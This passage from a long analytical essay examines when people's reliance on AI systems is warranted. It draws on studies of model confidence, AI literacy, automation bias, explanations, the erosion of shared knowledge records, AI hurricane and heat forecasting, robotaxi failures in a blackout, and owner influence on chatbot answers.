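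On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60.

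Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In the cases where wording and confidence matched, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The clinic's nurses could use their guideline when an answer was doubtful, but these participants could only guess.

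The models in this study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes but still cannot identify all of their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests on factual questions in which models' confidence scores typically have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper distinguishes calibration, here meaning that a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, from discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right three times in four and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not help users decide which answers to check.

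In the paper's simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 36 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and decline to answer the other 62.

Such a program would suit the clinic, though it sounds like a poor product. With the clinic's payoffs, following a program that is right 75% of the time on every case gives an average payoff of −2.5. If the program answered only those 38 cases and the nurses used the guideline for the rest, the average would be about 5.3, compared with 4 for the guideline alone. The paper finds that most leading models rarely refuse to answer and have high error rates as a result. A company that wants its product to seem useful on every question has little reason to change this.

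### Does AI literacy make people better users?

Powers and colleagues want to educate the public about AI so that people can decide when to trust it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most of the people they polled expected the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives they surveyed said they would aim AI products at better-informed customers.

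In one of the studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated, on a five-point scale, how much of four writing assignments they would leave to a chatbot. Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, of 401 online workers, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months. The link also appeared in a comparison of 27 countries. Among individuals, it was modest. When converted into correlations, the results of four of the studies range from about −0.07 to −0.32.

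People with lower scores thought AI less capable and feared its effects more, but they were also more likely to find it magical, and this feeling accounted for their greater interest. According to the American Marketing Association's research summary *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), stressing the "magic" of AI can encourage people to adopt it but may also lead them to overestimate it.

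These studies measured what people wanted to use or said they had used, and none tested whether they accepted wrong outputs. A student who would let a chatbot write a poem is not necessarily relying on it too much. The last study is more suggestive, since people who knew less were more willing to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humour, but less willing to use it for tasks that seem to need only qualities machines share, such as logic or computation. Knowledge therefore seems to make people more selective. But the researchers sorted tasks by whether they seemed to need human qualities, not by how well AI performs them, and language models have become good at many tasks that seem to need those qualities.

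*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people know how well they perform when using AI. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample without AI, but believed they had got 16.5 right. Their confidence was nearly as high when they were wrong (77 out of 100) as when they were right (82). ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so people did not, on average, improve on its answers.

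The second study suggests that AI did not make these people overconfident. Its 452 participants, some with AI and some without, could earn money for assessing their own scores accurately. The group with AI overestimated its score by 3.8 points and the group without AI by 3.9. AI raised scores, but people seem to overrate themselves on this test about as much with AI as without it.

In the first study, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores somewhat more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The study measured AI literacy with a questionnaire about people's own abilities, so those who generally overrate themselves may have done so on both measures. No part of the questionnaire was related to how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

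These results weaken the idea that people will rely on AI appropriately once they know how it works. They weaken Powers and colleagues' proposal less, which puts the use and ethics of AI ahead of algorithms. Fernandes and colleagues found a clear link with overestimation only for scores on technical understanding, not for those on critical appraisal or practical use.

### Training that changes what people do

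Several studies from 2026 tested training directly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils at a French middle school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. Two days later the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. A control group solved the same problems without having taken the workshop.

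The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher. As in Fernandes and colleagues' study, pupils' questionnaire answers about their own AI skills and habits of reflection did not reliably predict what they did.

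The evidence is encouraging but has some weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis covered 116 pupils and left out 27 who had attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also a short time, and nobody yet knows whether the pupils would still ask follow-up questions a year later.

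Doctors can be misled by AI errors even after 20 hours of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, and their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

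The two results are compatible if the errors in one study were easier to see than those in the other. An inadequate prompt tends to produce a vague or incomplete answer, and a pupil who has learned to compare the answer with the question can see that something is missing. A plausible wrong diagnosis has no such gap, so to catch it the doctor has to work through the case herself, which takes about as much effort as diagnosing it without help. General training can teach people to look for visible faults, but it does little to reduce the effort of finding hidden ones.

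Training can also lower trust without making it more accurate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people trained by playing the part of a language model reported higher AI literacy than a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both had read about AI's limitations. A uniform fall in trust helps people who trusted AI too much but harms those who trusted it too little. Feedback on a person's own behaviour may be more useful than general warnings. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback led learners to hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant.

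The clinic's nurses might learn more from an afternoon with 50 old X-rays, half of them cases the program got wrong, than from a course on neural networks. They would practise spotting the kinds of errors they will meet at work, and the clinic could measure whether they caught more afterwards.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Explainability is only weakly correlated with trust, although many designers have hoped that a system that explains itself would earn the right amount of trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in the abstract and weak in the text, but it is weak by the usual standards. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation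 in trust. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

A weak correlation need not mean that explanations fail, because a good explanation should increase trust in a sound system and reduce it in a faulty one. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who say that interpretable models simply let users work out whether to trust them. If explanations did this perfectly, and half the systems in the 90 studies were faulty, the average effect on trust could be zero. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which cannot show whether explanations helped people reject wrong outputs.

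Experiments that record each decision can show whether people distinguish an AI's good advice from its bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials, and participants decided each time whether to follow it. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each type of input, an explanation, or both. Participants followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the overall advice alone, and in 66.9% with both additions. The share rose because the extra information made people follow the adviser more often, but they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

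Anyone who had followed the adviser every time would have scored 75%, better than the average in any of the groups. Overall, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so their judgment was only slightly better than chance. The score also treats following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equally bad. With the clinic's payoffs, where a wrong treatment does great harm, always following the adviser would be worth −2.5, while the participants' pattern would be worth about 0.5 if they used the guideline whenever they rejected the adviser's advice. Even a weak ability to reject bad advice is therefore valuable when errors do great harm, although using the guideline alone would be better than either, at 4.

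In one study summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. In another, with 400 participants, researchers tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

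The evidence on citations conflicts. In the first of those studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. The 46 physicians relied on wrong advice more when it carried a supporting citation, resisting it 35% of the time instead of 92%. Citations also led them to adopt correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%. The studies may conflict because sources help people who open them but mislead those who treat a source's presence as proof.

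Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), found that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes an answer easy enough to verify that checking is worth the effort. For example, anyone can verify a highlighted route through a maze by tracing it. But a paragraph about why a patient probably has pneumonia takes a doctor to verify, and may only make the answer more persuasive. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that people defer more as outputs become harder to corroborate. Designers could therefore judge an explanation by how much it reduces the effort of verification, and a clinic choosing between two programs might prefer the one that links each recommendation to the exact line of the treatment guideline.

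### The community's record

A link to a guideline helps only if the guideline is correct. Most checks ultimately rely on a source that someone else maintains, such as a textbook, an encyclopedia, a forum or a register of drug side effects. AI can weaken these sources in several ways.

AI-written text makes agreement between sources less informative. Suppose two writers each get a fact wrong 10% of the time. If they work independently, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, so their agreement is good evidence. If both copy the answer from a chatbot that is also wrong 10% of the time, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and the second source adds nothing. Readers often cannot tell whether two sources are independent. The quality of the writing is little help, since AI can make a novice's work look like an expert's, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes.

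People can also plant falsehoods for chatbots to find. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a useless remedy can publish pages praising it. The chatbot's answer then includes a citation, which is what made the physicians so much worse at resisting wrong advice. A careful reader who follows the link will find a page that supports the answer. To detect the falsehood, she would have to investigate who wrote the page, which takes far more work than publishing it did.

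Human-maintained sources may also lose their maintainers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall partly to people getting answers directly from AI. Fewer visits could mean fewer editors, because Wikipedia's editors start out as readers. Someone who gets her answer from a chatbot does not see an outdated figure in the article, so she cannot correct it.

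Part of a community's knowledge consists of its members' skills. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. Those doctors are also the people a hospital would ask to check the AI. Learners may not notice such a loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, and did not realise that they had.

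### How sensible reliance can erode the record

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a community could damage its record even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. The model is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal.

Suppose many clinics share a record of which treatments work in their region. A clinic can handle a case in one of two ways. It can follow a chatbot that has learned from the record, or it can work the case out with its own tests and report the result, which corrects any errors in the record. Let q be the share of the record that is correct, and assume that the chatbot is right equally often. Let r be the share of cases in which clinics follow the chatbot. Diseases and drugs change, so correct entries go out of date at a rate d, while clinics that do their own work correct wrong ones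 at a rate of up to m:

dq/dt = m(1 − r)(1 − q) − dq

If r stays constant, the record settles at the level where corrections balance decay:

q = m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + d)

In this example, d = 0.06 and m = 1.14 per year. Under the decision rule's payoffs, following the chatbot is worth 10q − 40(1 − q), and working out the case is worth 4.

| Share of cases that follow the chatbot | Record correct | Value of following it | Average over all cases |
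|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 37% | 92.3% | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 61.4% | 88.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 79.2% | −0.4 | 0.5 |

When nobody uses the chatbot, the first clinic to try it gains 3.5 per case and does no noticeable harm to the record, and the next clinic is in the same position. Clinics keep gaining by switching until 61.4% of cases follow the chatbot. By then its accuracy has dropped to 88%, using it is worth no more than doing the work, and the average is 4, the same as before the chatbot existed. The clinics would have done best as a group to stop at about 37%, but no single clinic has a reason to hold back, because the benefit of its own reports goes almost entirely to others.

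The problem is worse because the harm is delayed. If every clinic switched at once, the chatbot would still be right 95% of the time on the first day, and a test that day would justify relying on it. Its accuracy would fall below 88% after about 15 months and reach 70% after five years, when following it would be worth −4.8. The clinics might not find out, because if they tested the chatbot against the shared record, both would be out of date in the same way and would still agree.

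One remedy in the model is to pay clinics about 2 for each case they work out and report, which would keep the share of clinics that follow the chatbot near 37%. Another is to pay curators to correct the record, whatever the clinics do. If the curators corrected errors at a rate of 0.44 a year, the chatbot's accuracy would stay at 88% even if every clinic followed it.

AI could plausibly do this curating itself, and cheaply, for errors that show up as contradictions, such as two articles that give different doses for the same drug. But if a local infection has become resistant to the usual antibiotic, the existing record won't show it. Somebody has to test patients and write down what happened, and in the model the clinics that follow the chatbot have stopped doing so.

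## The natural environment

Heat, dust, floods and local diseases can change how well an AI system works, but researchers have studied the natural environment less than the other four conditions. Most research on AI and nature is about AI's effects on the environment. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of these effects and found that 72% concerned energy use or carbon emissions.

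### Stating where a system works

People use AI systems in physical conditions that differ from those in which developers tested them. Makers of self-driving vehicles address this with an *operational design domain*, a written statement of the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. These can include the weather, the area, the time of day and the type of road. A domain might cover the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. If it starts to snow, a driverless taxi should recognise that it is leaving its domain and stop safely, while a less automated car should ask the driver to take over.

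A domain marks the conditions in which a system's test results apply, so whether reliance is warranted depends on the surroundings. If a self-driving car has driven a million kilometres in dry weather without a crash, that is good evidence that it will drive safely on the next dry day but poor evidence that it will do so in a blizzard.

A similar statement for the clinic's X-ray program might list the X-ray machines, age groups and lung diseases in its tests. The nurses could compare the list with their own equipment and patients in a few minutes, without knowing anything about neural networks. But if the list omitted old lung scars, the clinic could match every item and still get bad results. Somebody also has to notice when conditions move outside the domain, which is easy with snow and much harder with dust that builds up in a machine over a dry season.

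### Hurricane forecasts

The natural environment also changes after an AI system has been tested. Weather forecasting is the best case to study because forecasters have measured their accuracy for decades and the climate is changing. Physics-based models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI models learn from records of past weather, so a warming climate could produce conditions unlike any in their training data.

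So far, AI has forecast hurricane paths better than older methods. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official path forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

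Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that the two main physics-based systems forecast landfall at least a day later than it happened. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Anyone in Florida who relied on the older models would have had at least a day less to prepare than they expected.

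Forecasters have good grounds for relying on this model to predict a storm's path. After every storm, they compare its forecasts with what happened, so they would probably find out within a season if it got worse. The Atlantic record is limited, though. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that only one Atlantic storm became a hurricane in 2026, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific.

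A good record of forecasting storms' paths is also weak evidence that a model can forecast their strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. DeepMind's model forecast location better for about 90% of them, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The European forecasting centre's AI model did well on paths in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a guess from past averages, according to Lowry. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous year's storms. Before the correction, people could reasonably have relied on that model to decide which towns to evacuate, but not to decide whether a crane would survive the wind.

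A steady forecast can be better to act on than a more accurate one that keeps changing. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center warned that individual models can "wildly flip" between one run and the next. The centre's specialists decide which models best capture a storm and blend them, using live data from aircraft and satellites. They also change the official forecast gradually, even though this loses some accuracy, because a city cannot start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. DeepMind's model has now predicted storm paths more accurately than the centre at most time ranges for two years running, so the case for human review rests mainly on keeping forecasts steady and catching occasional serious failures.

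The centre has also worked with DeepMind to develop the models. Ann Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of cooperation in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a research agenda for AI in the environmental sciences. They find that research on trust has paid inconsistent attention to context and to how trust changes, and has often measured trust poorly. They want developers to involve users early, partly to reconcile fixed performance standards with the fact that trust depends on the situation. A forecaster who has helped develop a model is more likely to know which storms it handles badly, and knowing this makes her reliance on it better founded as well as stronger.

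### Record-breaking weather

Good average performance does not by itself justify relying on a system in rare events. If a river floods on one day every two years, a program that forecast "no flood" every day would be right 99.9% of the time but would never warn of a flood.

The share of floods that a program catches is a better measure, but a town would take a long time to learn it. A program that misses one flood in three still has a 13% chance of catching five in a row. To be 95% sure that the program catches at least nine floods in ten, the town would have to see it catch 29 in a row, which would take 58 years, and both the program and the river would have changed by then.

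Researchers get around this by pooling events from around the world. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the land into a grid and looked for squares where the weather broke the local record for that month. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records. Three leading AI models mostly beat the European centre's physics-based model on ordinary days, but did worse on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast range. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on such models alone for early warnings.

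Two papers from October 2026 dispute this reading. The AI models in that comparison each gave a single number, and their training pushed that number towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 44 °C, this training favours a forecast of 40 °C. If the record is 42 °C, that forecast doesn't show the even chance of a new record. Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen or more forecasts that shows the range of what might happen.

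Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI ensembles on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the European centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses about as much, but made it predict records too often. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) likewise finds that even single-number AI forecasts contain more usable information about records than physics-based ones do.

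*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based ensemble grew for heat well beyond the old records, while the results for wind were mixed. However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken, mainly because it had given those records a lower probability.

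Fewer false alarms are a benefit, since each one costs money and may make people slower to respond to the next. But they are weaker evidence that a model will perform well when extreme heat arrives. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases at the most extreme level, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. That comparison is biased toward the physics-based ensemble, which predicted such heat about eight times too often and so was bound to score well when the heat did occur.

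Together, these papers provide evidence that AI can forecast heat hotter than any in its training data. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres has good reason to prefer an AI ensemble to an uncorrected physics-based one. But the city should not treat the hottest forecast in the range as the worst that can happen. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against weather-station measurements, about half of the record temperatures were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

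### Places with few observations

Pooling the whole world's weather assumes that a model works about as well in one place as in another. Most AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, which combine observations with the output of a physics-based model. Where there are few weather stations, the reconstruction depends more on the physics-based model, and the AI inherits that model's errors. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites research in which temperature forecasts seven days ahead in rich countries were more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in poor ones. It also cites a comparison in which the European centre's AI model brought larger improvements to wealthier and more densely populated regions.

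*SAFE* (2025), an evaluation of several AI weather models, seems to contradict this by finding that errors grow faster in high-income countries as forecasts reach further ahead. Both results can be true. *SAFE* measures the size of the errors, and many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where the weather varies more from day to day and is probably harder to predict. The comparison that Mozaffari and colleagues cite measures how much AI improved on the older forecasts.

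A model that forecasts African rainfall better on average can still do worse in some regions. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European centre's physics-based one, after correcting all of them in the same way. The AI models were about 5% better at the median location. They did better in wet regions, but the physics-based model did better in dry highlands, where its finer grid captures more of the effect of mountains on rain. A forecaster in a dry highland district who chose an AI model for its continental average would be making the same mistake as the clinic that trusted results from city hospitals.

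AI lets a weather service without a supercomputer produce its own forecasts, but the service still needs observations to start from. Nath and colleagues describe Africa's network of rain gauges as sparse and shrinking.

Missing observations make forecasts worse and make it harder to tell how bad they are. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When the record of what happened is uncertain, nobody can say with much confidence how often a forecast was right. New rain gauges at a district's schools and clinics would therefore improve the forecasts and let people check them.

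Even an accurate warning does little for people who cannot act on it. Mozaffari and colleagues note that a precise forecast is of little use to someone without solid shelter, and that money for basic public health might achieve more than a better prediction of disease. In the decision rule, b, the benefit of acting on a correct output, is small for these people however high p is.

### When the power fails

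Storms, heat and power cuts can disable an AI system or its alternatives when people need them most. Suppose storms take up 4% of the year and knock out the clinic's X-ray program for half of that time. The program is then available 98% of the time overall but only 50% during storms. The same storms may flood the road to the hospital, so the nurses lose access to the radiologist as well.

Driverless taxis in San Francisco failed in a similar way on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). A storm or an earthquake could have had the same effect. Many cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped where they were, some in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

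Waymo had prepared for broken traffic lights. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation that this is the safest choice. The company said that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, and promised to improve the software. But the cars depended on contact with remote staff, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also took down mobile phone networks.

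A check that works on ordinary days can fail in an emergency. Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and usually receive 10, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 90 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 10 minutes in the road. The decision rule treats k, the cost of a check, as fixed, but in a blackout k rises steeply because every car needs checking at the same time.

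An operational design domain that lists dark traffic signals and weak phone coverage as separate items could miss this problem, since a car may cope with either one alone but not with both together. Makers would need to test the whole fleet under the combinations of conditions that a disaster produces. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars blocking the roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. This would mostly harm people who had never chosen to rely on the cars, including anyone waiting for an ambulance.

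### Local ecological knowledge

People who make their living from the land often have their own ways of predicting floods, droughts and storms. They can use this knowledge to check an AI system's forecasts and can fall back on it when the system fails, but they may stop passing it on if they come to depend on the system.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) include the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among AI's harms. They use "systemic risks" to mean harms that come from building AI into economies and infrastructure, rather than from the electricity and water it uses directly. They trace these risks to concentrated power, weak governance, commercial pressure and opaque technology. Such conditions can make a technology hard for people to give up later.

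The assessment is better evidence that this could happen than that it is happening widely. It rests on a narrative review, for which one author selected the literature, and on six interviews, two each on farming and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. Schön and colleagues state that the interviews only illustrate their framework, and acknowledge that they considered mainly literature in English. This particularly weakens the assessment on local knowledge, since many people who hold such knowledge do not publish in English, or at all.

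Local knowledge can be worth keeping even when it is much less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI forecast misses 10% of a village's floods, while elders who watch the river and the behaviour of animals miss 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of floods, so a village that acts on either warning will be unprepared for less than half as many floods as one that uses the forecast alone. It will also have more false alarms, but these may be acceptable if moving to higher ground is easy.

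If the younger villagers never learn the signs, the village goes back to missing 10%. The village would then be right to rely more heavily on the AI, as the clinic was when its alternative got worse, even though the village would be less safe.

Local signs can become unreliable too. A tree that once flowered just before the rains may flower weeks early in a warmer climate, which can mislead an elder who learned the sign as a child as easily as a model trained on data from the same decades. The village could keep a simple log of what the elders expected, what the AI forecast and what the river did, and after some years it would have evidence of how reliable each is.

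### Energy and water use

It is a separate, moral question whether a system's use of energy and water can make it wrong to rely on. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a projection that data centres will need 4.5% of the world's electricity by 2030, though data centres also do much work unrelated to AI.

On one view, environmental damage bears on whether to use an AI system but not on whether to believe its output. An X-ray program, for example, is equally accurate whether or not its computers run on gas. The damage is one more amount to subtract in the decision rule, and a correct diagnosis will usually outweigh it. This view holds that governments should deal with the damage by taxing pollution or cleaning up the electricity supply, and that a nurse should not have to calculate emissions before treating a child.

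The other answer is that environmental damage can make reliance unwarranted, however useful the system is to its user. The harm falls largely on other people, many of whom never agreed to it and get none of the benefit. The user's own gain doesn't cancel the wrong done to them. The tiny effect of a single request is no defence either, because each animal on an overgrazed pasture also makes almost no difference by itself. Schön and colleagues want developers to pass a proportionality test, which weighs social benefits against environmental damage and injustice, before they release a model or deploy it on a large scale.

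The first answer is right about belief, since pollution is not evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. The second is right that an action can be wrong even when the belief behind it is sound. For most single uses with a serious purpose, the environmental harm is probably too small to determine whether relying on the system is warranted. It could do so when the benefit is trivial, or when a much less harmful tool would work equally well.

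AI sometimes does less environmental harm than the alternatives. Google DeepMind's AI model can produce a 15-day weather forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while physics-based models need a supercomputer, so a forecaster who wants to save energy has a reason to use the AI model. The case against reliance is strongest where the damage is local and severe, for instance if a data centre draws on the wells of a town in drought. Making the system more accurate would not address the residents' complaint.

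## Who controls the system and who bears its errors

An AI system's errors can fall on people other than those who chose the system and set its aims, and the people affected may have had no say. Similarly, when a data centre draws on a town's wells, the residents live with the effects of someone else's decision.

### Relational and structural power

The political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise would not, from structural power. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) summarises her idea of structural power as the ability to shape the framework within which others have to act. For their structural power field, Powers and colleagues cite a 2021 essay by Tanner Mirrlees that uses both concepts to analyse the largest technology companies.

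A company exercises relational power when it persuades a government to drop a clause from a bill, and an observer can see who won the dispute. Structural power often involves no visible dispute. Bosoer reports in *Between retreat and return* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the world market for cloud computing in 2024. A firm that wants to build an AI system on rented computers will probably do so on the terms of one of these three, without anyone having threatened or persuaded it. Bosoer argues that many states, rather than retreating, now want more control over digital infrastructure because they have noticed how much they depend on these companies.

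The clinic could meet both kinds of power. If the supplier of its X-ray program refuses to fix a fault, the nurses at least know whom to argue with. If only one program can read the files from the clinic's old X-ray machine, the nurses may never dispute that limit with anyone. In the decision rule, structural power helps set the value of the alternative, a, and the cost of a check, k, before the nurses decide anything.

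### Whose aims the system serves

In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) took this as evidence that Musk had turned the service into a personal mouthpiece. But Willison found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk, and thought the model had probably inferred that it should from Musk's ownership of xAI. The company then changed Grok's instructions.

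If Willison was right, an owner's opinions can influence a chatbot's answers without anyone intending it. The lack of intent matters for judging Musk, but much less for a user who asked about a war and got an answer that drew on Musk's opinions.

A later study shows how hard it is to trace such influence. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers at Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked chatbots to choose candidates in nearly 500 election races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while OpenAI's GPT leaned toward Democrats. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its preference seems to have come largely from the sources it searched. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests, but none of this establishes that Musk caused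 the result.

This kind of bias is hard to detect from a system's average accuracy, because it is concentrated in the subjects the system's owner cares about. A chatbot could be excellent at chemistry and still be a poor guide to an election. A user who knows the owner's interests can allow for the bias, much as a nurse can allow for the X-ray program's weakness if she knows it is better with adults than with children. Users lack that knowledge when the system's instructions are hidden.

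Advertising raises the same problem, though users sometimes have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the sponsor's influence in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The paper finds that educating users does not solve the problem of harmful products. Users who don't suspect that a recommendation is sponsored also have no reason to make the request.

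### Who pays for errors

The decision rule assumed that all gains and losses fall on one person. Suppose instead that a health authority chooses the X-ray program for the clinic. The authority counts the full benefit of correct treatments but bears only a tenth of the harm from wrong ones, so h is 4 for the authority and 40 for everyone together. Unchecked reliance is then better for the authority than the guideline whenever the program is right more than 57% of the time, but the threshold rises to 88% when all the harm is counted.

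The authority also has less reason to pay for checks. If the program is right 80% of the time and a check costs 3, unchecked reliance is worth 7.2 to the authority and checked reliance is worth 5.8, so it will skip the checks. Counting the patients' losses in full lowers the value of unchecked reliance to 0 and leaves checked reliance at 5.8. Skipping the checks is therefore bad for the patients, even if the authority knows the program's accuracy exactly.

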